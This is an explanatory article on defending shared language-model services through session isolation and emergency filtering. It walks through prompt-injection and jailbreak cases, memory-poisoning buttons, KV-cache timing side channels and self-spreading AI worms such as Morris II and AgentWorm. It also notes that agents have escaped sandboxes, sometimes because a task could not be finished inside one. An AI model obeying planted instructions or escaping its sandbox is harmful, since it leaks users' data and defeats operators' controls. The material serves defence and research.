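# Session isolation and emergency prompt filtering as defences for deployed language models

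## Prompt attacks on a shared service and the two defences

Session isolation and emergency prompt filtering are two defences for services that offer one language model to many users. Someone who controls part of the text the model reads can often change what it does, for one user or for thousands. A session is one user's or agent's series of exchanges with the model, together with the associated text and state. Session isolation is a permanent measure that keeps each session's text, memory, computation and credentials separate from every other session's. An emergency filter is a rule or a classifier (a model that scores how likely text is to be an attack) that the operator quickly adds to block an attack already observed.

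An agent is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps. A hijacked agent can do more harm than a hijacked chatbot because it can send emails or delete files, not just write text.

### The path of a request

Suppose a company runs an assistant for recruiters, and a recruiter opens a session and asks it to score a candidate's CV. The service puts a system prompt before her question, containing the operator's standing instructions, such as to score CVs against the job description and never to guess a candidate's age. It also fetches the CV from a document store and adds the text. It may add persistent memory, which is notes the assistant stores in one session and reads in later ones, such as this recruiter's preference for short summaries. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces a reply. Here, that is the system prompt, the question, the CV and any notes.

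The model then answers or requests a tool call by outputting the name of a function and some arguments. The surrounding software runs the function, for instance to book an interview in a calendar, and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again, and this may repeat many times before the recruiter gets her answer. Finally, the service stores the transcript, any new memory notes and whatever the tools changed. Some of that state will enter the context of a later request.

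*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated testing for prompt injection, represents the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user message, and d is the data segments (retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, messages from other agents and memory). The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as data, but no mechanism enforces this.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from the command so that the database engine can never run it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix does not work for language models. A model processes its whole context, instructions and data alike,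 as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training can make it more likely to follow the operator's instructions than similar wording in a document, but cannot guarantee that it will.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, the recruiter might ask for a short story about the candidate's last birthday party that includes the number of candles on the cake. If the model complies, it has guessed the candidate's age, which the system prompt forbids.

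In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter gets a misleading score and may never find out why.

Papers differ in how they distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by adversary, who is the user in a jailbreak and a third party in an injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies them by effect, so breaking a safety policy can be one of the goals of an injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats them as successive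 steps of one attack: injection gets the attacker's text into the context, and jailbreaking then overcomes the model's training to refuse. It also counts a user who types an override as a "direct" injector. For a shared service, the division by adversary is the most practical because it determines whether the operator should examine the user's prompt or the documents around it.

An injection often needs no jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues point out that getting into the context may be enough when the planted text asks for something the model would do anyway. Approving a CV is part of the recruiting assistant's job, and sending an email is part of the job of an agent that runs a user's browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the company's automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user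 later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation in the user's name. The same post also lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page the agent opens as routes for injection.

### How an attack spreads

The simplest way for an attack to spread between sessions is copying. A recruiter who finds that the birthday story works can post it on a forum, and others can paste it into their own sessions. This requires no technical link between the sessions, only a prompt that works more than once, as many do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by planting text in what the models read. Some attack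 strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 test scenarios and to several families of models. This figure may slightly overstate how well attacks transfer, because contestants could watch a strategy succeed against one model and adapt it for the next.

An attack can also spread through a store that several sessions read. The doctored CV sits in the recruiting company's document store, and every recruiter who asks about that candidate brings the hidden line into her own context, so the attacker only has to plant it once. Brodt and colleagues write that "a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it".

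Text planted in an assistant's persistent memory can usually affect only one user's later sessions. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 ordinary businesses, that were meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. How well this worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft counted only the attempts, not how many memories changed. The researchers traced the trend to free tools, including a ready-made software package, that add such buttons to any website, so other companies could copy the attack and reach new users.

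Finally, one agent can pass instructions to another. Suppose the recruiting service has a screening agent that summarises CVs and a scheduling agent that books interviews based on those summaries. If the hidden line survives into a summary, the scheduling agent receives it from the screening agent and may act on it, with access to calendars that the screening agent never had. In the extreme case, the instruction also makes each agent send it onward, so it spreads like a computer worm.

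### Where isolation and filtering act

Both defences act at several points on the request path.

| Step | Session isolation | Emergency filter |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt arrives | Ties it to one user's session and permissions | Compares it with the known attack and can stop it |
| The service assembles the context | Admits only documents and notes that this session may read | Can scan fetched text for the planted instructions |
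| The model produces a reply | Keeps one session's data out of another's computation | Can check the reply before the user receives it |
| The model requests a tool call | Supplies this session's credentials and no others | Can check the call before the software runs it |
| The service stores state | Writes only to this session's own stores | Can keep flagged text out of memory |

The table has a row on computation because sessions share hardware, and the serving system can leak text from one to another without any prompt attack. A hijacked model does the most damage through tool calls, which have their own row. Red Hat, a software company, advises in a guide to testing these applications that each tool should verify authorisation itself and never leave that decision to the model. An agent that follows a planted instruction then still lacks the permissions to carry it out.

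Isolation can stop an attack from spreading through a store or between agents. A planted note cannot reach a second account if only the first account can read the memory that holds it, and a scheduling agent that accepts only a candidate's number and a date, with no free text, cannot be passed a hidden line. But isolation also makes the service less useful. Recruiters share a CV store because they want to read the same CVs, and an assistant with no memory would be immune to Microsoft's buttons but would forget every preference. Operators therefore isolate only in part, and an attack can still spread through any channel they leave open.

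Public web pages are a harder case because the operator does not control them and thousands of sessions may fetch the same doctored page. Perfect separation between the sessions would limit what each hijacked session could access, but it would not prevent the attack from reaching each of them.

Session isolation does not stop a jailbreak from being copied, because each person who copies it enters it in a new session and nothing passes between sessions for isolation to block. The operator has to recognise the prompt itself, which a filter can do. Retraining the model also helps. OpenAI describes a loop in which newly discovered attacks go straight into the training of the next version of its browser agent. A filter can block known attacks until the retrained model is ready.

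Attackers can evade filters by rewording the attack. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase the same instruction. Isolation creates another weakness. Kurakin and colleagues repeat an example from a 2024 position paper by David Glukhov and colleagues: listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrative tasks in separate sessions, but together they make a ransomware attack. A filter that checks each session on its own will pass all three.

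### Why operators plan for attacks that succeed

By autumn 2026, the best models resisted most recorded attacks. In an earlier competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, contestants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. Attack success rates per attempt were already low, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that when researchers replayed attacks from the same competition series against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

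A low success rate per attempt protects a service less than it seems to. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In the competition, successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. But the conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what a single planted text can do, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

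Attackers also revise failed attacks to beat the particular defence they face, and these revised attacks are called adaptive attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks against attack text planted in web pages. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. The testers then made up to 64 attempts per task, changing the text in response to what the agent did. Success rose to 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. An operator therefore learns rather little about future attacks by confirming that an old one fails.

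Kurakin and colleagues tested a more adaptive attack, in which 16 cooperating agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In every scenario the aim was to make the target model call one tool unrelated to the user's task. The most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 66 scenarios, and the other six models did so in between 1 and 10. The researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so these figures reflect the models alone. They had also chosen harmless tool calls, so a model could not resist by recognising that an action was dangerous. In a separate, smaller test with the surrounding defences on, a weaker attacker with 25 queries per scenario succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios.

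Real incidents are rarer on record than these numbers might suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few, although practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running in the August 2026 risk ranking by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. Laboratory rates measure what a skilled and persistent attacker could do, but so far few people seem to have seriously tried, or few victims have noticed.

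OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved, and David C thinks it may never be curable in the way that SQL injection was. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds a reason why better filters alone will not solve the problem. The most effective real attacks now resemble the confidence tricks that people play on each other, such as a believable email about a routine task. To classify such a message as malicious, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

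The post compares the agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The company accepts that some customers will successfully lie to the employee, so its payment system caps the refunds each customer can get. OpenAI applies the same thinking to ChatGPT by looking for pairs of a source, through which an attacker can influence the model, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

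## Keeping users' sessions separate in the serving system

Session isolation limits whose data a hijacked session can reach, and so complements ChatGPT's confirmation step, which limits what the session can send out. Isolation requires several mechanisms because a request passes through databases, graphics processors (GPUs) and sometimes a machine where an agent runs code, all of which serve many users at once. The best-documented failures came from software bugs and shortcuts that save computing time, and did not require a prompt attack.

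### Stored conversations and account data

A service stores each conversation under its user's account and loads only that account's records when the user signs in. If this separation fails, users can read each other's data directly.

In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history, and may have shown them the first message of someone else's new conversation. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the same bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but never full card numbers. OpenAI believes that very few people saw someone else's details, because they would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular settings page during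 those hours.

The cause was a bug in the software that fetched user data from Redis, a fast temporary store. ChatGPT's server kept a pool of open connections to Redis, and different users' requests shared each connection. A connection worked like two queues, one for requests and one for answers. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection received it. Usually this answer had the wrong format and caused an error, but occasionally the format matched and a user saw someone else's data. A change to the server on 20 March caused a surge of cancellations, which gave every connection a small chance of returning the wrong data. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it.

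Connectors, which link assistants to other companies' software, need the same kind of check. Asana, which makes project management software, launched one on 1 May 2025 using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services. Jessica Lyons of The Register reported that Asana discovered a flaw on 4 June and took the connector offline from 5 to 17 June. The security company UpGuard (2025) writes that the bug could have shown people data from other organisations, though only within the types of project, team and task their own permissions covered. The bug affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Nobody had attacked the system. Asana did not explain the coding error in its incident report, so outsiders cannot tell which check failed.

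### The key-value cache

Sessions also share the results of earlier computation. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens to calculate how much weight each value gets. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so they stay the same for the rest of the conversation. The server stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token of the reply.

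Two prompts that begin with the same text have the same keys and values for that text. A provider can therefore keep those keys and values after a reply ends and reuse them for the next prompt that starts the same way. The recruiting service sends the same system prompt with every request, and with caching the model processes it only once. Replies start sooner and the provider needs less GPU time. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) notes that OpenAI passes on part of the saving with a 90% discount on cached input for its GPT-5 models. Sharing one cache among all customers saves the most, because any customer's prompt can then speed up any other's.

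But an unusually fast reply also reveals that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. If all accounts share one cache, that earlier prompt may have come from another user's account.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for caches shared between accounts in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. In half of the measurements, a "victim" account sent a prompt, then an "attacker" account sent one with the same first 95% and timed the reply. In the other half, the attacker sent an entirely new prompt. If the two accounts had separate caches, the two sets of 250 timings should have looked alike. The researchers counted a difference only if its p-value was below 10⁻⁸.

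Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers they tested, and at 7 of these, different customers shared a cache. The 7 included OpenAI, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model shared the cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

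### A timing attack in numbers

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that reusing the cached beginning of a prompt saved 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU running a small model.

Suppose a headhunter starts a prompt with a 4,096-token (roughly 3,000-word) draft contract for a company's next chief executive. A journalist has obtained a copy and wants to know whether anyone is working with it. She sends the model random text of the same length to see how long a reply normally takes to start, and then sends the draft. If the second reply starts about 300 milliseconds sooner, someone else has recently used that text, although she cannot tell who. Only her first test with the draft is reliable, because her own prompt also puts the draft in the cache.

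Other people's requests make the timing less reliable. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this on a live server with real users. The timing gap between cached and uncached replies, divided by their normal variation, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two automated clients began sending extra requests. Adding more clients made little difference. Sun and Xiao saw the same effect with 1,024-token texts. On a server running at a quarter to half of its capacity, the typical gap shrank to between 1 and 16 milliseconds, while individual replies varied by 43 to 91 milliseconds.

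Sun and Xiao found a way around this. The server processes its queue in steps, and when it can skip part of one prompt, every request waiting behind that prompt moves forward. The attacker therefore sends a burst of small requests just before and after the text in question and counts how many steps the server takes to answer them. Slow traffic elsewhere in the queue delays the steps but does not change the count.

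The researchers tested the attack on their own server while replaying traffic recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They scored it by its advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the same probability when it is not. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. With the server at up to half its capacity, the attack scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens, using 20 to 176 requests per text. At three quarters of capacity, the score ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes deleted the victim's text from the cache to free memory.

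Even such a reliable test can produce misleading results for an attacker who tries many guesses. In a version of the attack that reports a guess as cached only when the evidence is clear, the false-positive rate was below 0.61%, with 95% confidence. If 1 in 100 of the attacker's guesses is in the cache and the test catches nearly all of those, a positive result is correct at least 62% of the time (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0061) ≈ 0.62). If only 1 in 1,000 is in the cache, that minimum falls to 14%.

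These attacks only confirm a text that the attacker already has. Reading an unknown prompt is much harder, because the attacker has to guess it piece by piece and check each guess by measuring the response time. Gu and colleagues tried this and could not do it reliably, since one extra cached token hardly changes the response time and one wrong guess invalidates all the guesses after it. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reports recovering 91.5% of tokens in a simulation, with about 119 queries per recovered token. Gu and colleagues object that the attack ran without network delays, relied on knowing what kinds of prompt to expect, and cleared the cache between measurements.

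Later papers disagree about how well such attacks work. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for three of them. Abu Bakar, summarising the same research, reports only 62% exact recovery on medical prompts for one of the three, InputSnatch.

The realistic danger lies between these cases, where an attacker knows most of a prompt and wants to fill in a name or an account number. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, used an automated detector to search four collections of prompts for personal details. In the three collections of conversations, it found such details in between 19% and 27% of prompts. The researchers then hid these details and asked a small language model to guess them from the surrounding text. It guessed correctly in up to 52.5% of cases. This experiment did not involve a timing attack, but it suggests that an attacker would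 often have good guesses to test.

### Separate caches and their cost

The standard remedy is to make one customer's cached text unusable for another. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block a label that it calculates from the block's text and the previous label. It reuses a block if it already has one with the same label. An operator can add a secret value called a salt to the first calculation:

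label₁ = H(salt, block₁), and labelₙ = H(labelₙ₋₁, blockₙ)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that is practically unique to it. Each label depends on the one before, so a different salt changes all of them. Customers with different salts therefore never have matching labels, even if they send identical text, and cannot learn anything about each other's prompts from response times. According to Sun and Xiao, commercial providers now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account.

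This protection fails when many people use the same account. Fahey tested OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers, in November and December 2025. By default, OpenRouter used its own credentials, so each provider treated all OpenRouter users as one customer. Fahey tried one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. He found no sharing of cached prompts between accounts when he contacted the providers directly, but all three shared them through OpenRouter. Groq reported that part of the prompt had come from the cache in every test across accounts, and OpenAI reported this in 4.8% of tests. Fireworks did not report cache use, but its replies started after an average of 386 milliseconds for cached prompts and 428 for new ones. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged the findings, but Fahey heard nothing further.

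The recruiting service has the same weakness if it sends every recruiter's requests through one account, because the model provider then cannot tell the recruiters apart and so cannot separate them. Sun and Xiao recommend that the service send a different salt for each group of users it wants to isolate.

Salting requires extra time and memory. The server has to process the shared beginning again for every isolated group, which takes about 300 milliseconds for 4,096 tokens on Sun and Xiao's hardware. In a conversation, this delay mostly affects the first message, because later messages can reuse the session's own cache.

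The memory overhead can be larger. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in their main experiments, has 32 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each for every token. At two bytes per number, one token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, and a system prompt of 4,096 tokens takes up half a gibibyte. A hundred sessions could share one copy of the prompt's keys and values, but complete isolation would require a hundred copies, or 50 gibibytes, more than the memory of the L40S GPU in those experiments.

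How much a service loses by keeping users' caches separate depends on how often different users send the same text. Gu and colleagues expect the loss to be modest because strangers rarely write prompts with long identical beginnings. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which up to 30% of requests reused text from other users and between 9% and 60% reused text from the same user. Their own system, CacheSolidarity, reused up to 70% more cached text than complete isolation and cut response times by up to 30%. Abu Bakar cites similar figures for SafeKV, which isolates only text it classifies as sensitive. On one large model, SafeKV reduced the extra delay before the first token from about 50% with separate caches to about 12%. These figures come from developers of alternatives to complete isolation and describe cases that favour those alternatives, so complete isolation probably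 slows a typical service less than they suggest.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. CacheSolidarity lets one user benefit from another's cached text once, then marks the text and restricts further sharing. Sun and Xiao could detect both the first use and the mark, with an advantage of about 0.98. Random delays do not help much either, because reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required an average delay of between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, far more than the cache saves.

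Sun and Xiao also prove that no method can avoid this trade-off for customers who stay within normal rate limits. If the attacker's advantage is at most ε, a customer's benefit from text that k other accounts wrote is at most of order kε, because any benefit the customer can notice is also evidence that the text was in the cache. With no leakage, only the provider can benefit from the sharing, for example by using less energy.

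A compromise is to share only text that is not secret. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding the salt where a common template ends and a user's own text begins. The recruiting service could then keep one copy of its system prompt and separate everything after it. An attacker could still find out that someone uses the template, but this matters little if the template is public.

### Requests in the same batch

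A GPU works most efficiently on many requests at once, so the server combines several users' requests into a batch. On Sun and Xiao's hardware, vLLM by default processed up to 2,048 tokens from up to 256 requests in each step. vLLM tracks which keys and values belong to each request, and the model uses only that request's keys and values when it writes the reply. If this tracking failed, one user's text could influence or appear in another's answer.

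Even when sessions are kept separate, requests in the same batch affect each other's speed. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, a new prompt arrived while 16 replies were in progress. The next six tokens of those replies came between 8 and 279 milliseconds sooner if the beginning of the new prompt was in the cache. Users can also exploit the shared capacity to slow others down. Sun and Xiao describe work by Wang and colleagues (2026), who measured the pauses between words in their own replies to estimate how full the server's memory was, then used the estimate to time an attack that disrupts the service.

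Batching can also slightly change the content of a reply. Computers round numbers as they add them up, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests are in the batch. A small difference in rounding occasionally makes the model choose a different word. Special GPU programs can make the result independent of the batch, but the version of vLLM that Sun and Xiao tested did not have them. These differences make it harder to prove that nothing leaks, although they are not known to reveal what other users wrote.

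Sun and Xiao cite one attack that did recover text through a batch, described in a 2024 paper by Itay Yona and colleagues. It targeted mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network called experts. In the design they attacked, each expert selects a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's. The attackers could read the other user's prompt by observing the effects of this displacement. However, they needed a copy of the model and control over which requests shared a batch, and an ordinary customer of a commercial service has neither.

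An operator can avoid all of these effects by giving a customer separate GPUs, but this is expensive if the customer sends too few requests to keep them busy.

### Sandboxes for agents that run code

If agents from many sessions run code on the same computer without further protection, a program from one session could read another's files or copy its passwords. A sandbox prevents this by restricting which files, processes and network addresses the program can reach.

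OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can create a separate sandbox for each session. McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide for the security company Sophos, that OpenClaw then runs the session's tool calls in a Docker container instead of directly on the machine that hosts the agent. A container gives programs their own files and hides other programs from them. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the sandbox "is not a perfect security boundary".

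A virtual machine offers stronger separation because it has its own kernel, but it needs more memory and usually takes longer to start. McKerchar recommends running agents in a remote or cloud environment where possible, since this separates files and processes better than a sandbox on the user's own computer.

Many sandboxes are off by default. Users have to switch on the ones in OpenClaw and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sandbox uses the kernel to restrict file and network access. McKerchar also notes that agents have escaped from sandboxes, sometimes because they were told to and sometimes because they could not finish a task inside one.

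### Credentials

The recruiting service's scheduling agent needs access to calendars. Giving every session the same token, a digital key that opens all recruiters' calendars, is the simplest solution, but it lets a single hijacked session change any of them, however well the service separates its conversations, caches and sandboxes. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists tokens with excessive permissions as a way for attackers to move from one system to another. To isolate the sessions, the service has to issue each one a token that works only for the current recruiter, and preferably only for the calendar and actions the task requires.

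The service should also keep the token away from the agent, because a hijacked agent could send it to an attacker. McKerchar describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the agent writes a request without the token, and a separate program adds the token before passing the request on, so it never enters the agent's context. But the agent still chooses the address, and if the program accepts any address, a hijacked agent can have the token sent to the attacker's server.

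In the stricter arrangement, the agent can only choose from a list of fixed operations, such as "book interview", and fill in details like the date. A separate program holds the token, sends the request to a preset address and returns the result. The agent can no longer redirect the token, but developers have to define every operation in advance and the agent cannot try an unfamiliar service. McKerchar found no single product that fully implements this arrangement, and suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections.

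Neither arrangement stops an agent from misusing an operation it is allowed to perform. Suppose a recruiter's session has its own history, cache, container and token, and all of them work as intended. She asks the agent to read a CV that contains a hidden instruction to email her list of candidates to an outside address. If the agent is allowed to read the list and send emails, it can follow that instruction without seeing the token, leaving the sandbox or touching another session.

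Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The resulting harm depends on the session's permissions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless to a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can change a database. Isolation prevents the attacker from directly reaching the recruiter's colleagues, provided that her session cannot write to memory or documents that their sessions will read. It does not protect the recruiter herself, because her session needs access to her candidate list and mailbox.

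## How injected instructions spread between sessions and agents

Channels that operators leave open between sessions carry injected instructions as easily as ordinary text. If an injected instruction includes a command for each model to pass it on, it becomes a worm and keeps spreading without further help from its author.

### The channels that products leave open

Persistent memory carries text from one session to later ones within the same account. Brodt and colleagues call this "retrieval-independent" persistence because a stored note returns in every later session, whatever the user asks about. Such a note can also give an attacker lasting control. The paper describes an October 2024 demonstration in which a note planted in ChatGPT's memory contained an instruction to keep fetching new commands from a GitHub page. Whoever controlled the page could then change the attack without reaching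 the victim again.

Instructions planted in shared documents and mailboxes can reach more people, but less reliably. Assistants often search these sources through a retrieval store, a database that finds the passages most similar to a request. The software represents the meaning of each passage and of the request as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds the passages with the closest embeddings to the context. A planted instruction therefore has no effect until someone makes a request that resembles the text around it.

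An agent reads a message from another agent as part of its current task, so an injected instruction in that message can reach it without a search or a later session.

### From a CV to another company's assistant

Suppose a candidate's CV contains hidden text with instructions for the model to remember that candidates from a certain agency need no reference checks, and to repeat the whole text in any email about hiring. On Monday a recruiter asks for a summary of the CV, and the hidden text enters the model's context. The model uses its memory tool to save the text as one of the recruiter's preferences, and the recruiter then closes the session.

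On Thursday the recruiter opens a new session about a different candidate. The software loads her saved preferences before her question, and the planted note is now among them, with nothing to show that it came from a CV. She asks for an email to a hiring manager at a client company. The model adds the hidden text below the signature, and she sends the email without reading to the end. The client's own assistant saves incoming mail in a retrieval store. When the hiring manager next asks it to write about a vacancy, it retrieves the recruiter's email, including the hidden instruction.

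Any of these steps can fail. The model may ignore the text or shorten the note until the second request disappears, the client's assistant may retrieve other emails instead, and the recruiter may notice the odd paragraph. If four steps each worked 70% of the time, the whole sequence would work about 24% of the time. But the stored note remains after a failure, so the sequence could still succeed with each new email.

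### The first experiments, in 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the first such worm and called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They wrote their own email assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and used similar past emails as context for each draft. They gave it the mailboxes of 20 employees of the energy company Enron, each containing 100 real emails, and added one attack email to every mailbox. The attack email consisted of a harmless opening, a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the text into the reply, and a request to append private details from other emails.

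The assistant first had to retrieve the attack email, and whether it did depended heavily on the email's harmless opening. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox for each draft, it picked up an attack email that began with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for one that began with a generic greeting. An attacker who knows where the victims work can therefore get the email retrieved much more often than one who doesn't.

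In the main test the assistant wrote 3,000 emails. With 20 past emails in the context, about 20% of its replies and expanded drafts contained both some private information and a complete copy of the attack, which would spread the worm. This happened less often when the assistant wrote from only a subject line, because it retrieved the attack email less often.

Cohen and colleagues also simulated chains of 20 hops, in which each employee's assistant received the email the previous one had written. The copy and the private data both survived more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, then declined to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. But the researchers placed the attack email in the context at every hop, so these figures leave out the retrieval step, where many infections would fail.

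The worm could change the text of an email but not its address, so the private details went to the next recipient rather than to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that "zero-click", Cohen and colleagues' term for their worm, means only that the recipient does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. The software still has to store, retrieve and process the email automatically.

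Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's output with its input, since a worm has to reproduce itself in the output. It caught every worm in the tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate traffic. It also worked on jailbreak wordings and a collection of emails that were new to it.

In *Prompt Infection* (October 2024), Lee and Tiwari studied how injected instructions spread between agents that work as a team, rather than between mailboxes. They simulated a chain in which one agent read a web page, PDF or email and others planned, summarised, edited and wrote the answer. To steal data, the attack had to take over at least three agents: one to read the document, one to fetch records from a database and one to write code that sent the records out.

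The agents communicated in one of two ways. In one, every agent saw all previous messages. In the other, each agent saw only part of the history, from the agents before it, and the attack succeeded about 20% less often. Limiting what agents saw helped only a little against an instruction that copied itself. It helped far more against one that could not copy itself, which rarely got past the second agent. Attacks failed more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the stronger GPT-4o, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo made more mistakes when copying the instruction or carrying it out.

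Lee and Tiwari also built simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One infected agent infected a town of 10 in an average of 4.7 rounds and a town of 50 in about 11. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were, and a language model rated their importance. The model gave the plain attack text 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three rounds. When the attack text also included a request for a high rating, the model gave it 10, and the infection took over the town. An attacker can therefore exploit a memory system that relies on a model to rate importance by putting instructions in the text being rated.

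The defences Lee and Tiwari tested worked poorly alone. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Inserting a special symbol to distinguish agents' messages from the user's stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through once they adapted the attack to it. The two measures together stopped all the attacks, but Lee and Tiwari wrote those attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

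### Worms on real agent software

Both 2024 experiments used software the researchers built themselves. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (March 2026) attacked an unmodified version of OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose optional sandbox the previous section described. They ran several copies on an isolated network, linked only by a simulated chat channel.

OpenClaw keeps its working rules in a text file that the agent can edit, and loads this file into the system prompt at the start of every session. The worm gets an agent to add two rules to the file. One makes the agent carry out the attacker's task whenever a session starts, and the other makes it pass the worm on whenever it posts in a shared channel. This works without a jailbreak because the request looks like routine setup advice from a colleague.

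Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models and three routes of infection. A trial counted as a success only if the worm stored itself, ran after a restart and then passed itself on. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. They also started 30 infection chains by each route and followed them for up to five hops.

| Route | Attack success rate | Average length of chain |
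|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page that holds the instructions | 51% | 4.1 hops |
| Add-on from a public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 hops |
| Instructions written out in a chat message | 55% | 3.0 hops |

The chains that relied on chat messages were the shortest because each model rewrote the instructions slightly. After a few hops, an order from a "coordinator" had become a suggestion from a peer. Web pages and add-ons stay the same no matter how many agents recommend them, but defenders can take down the single page or package.

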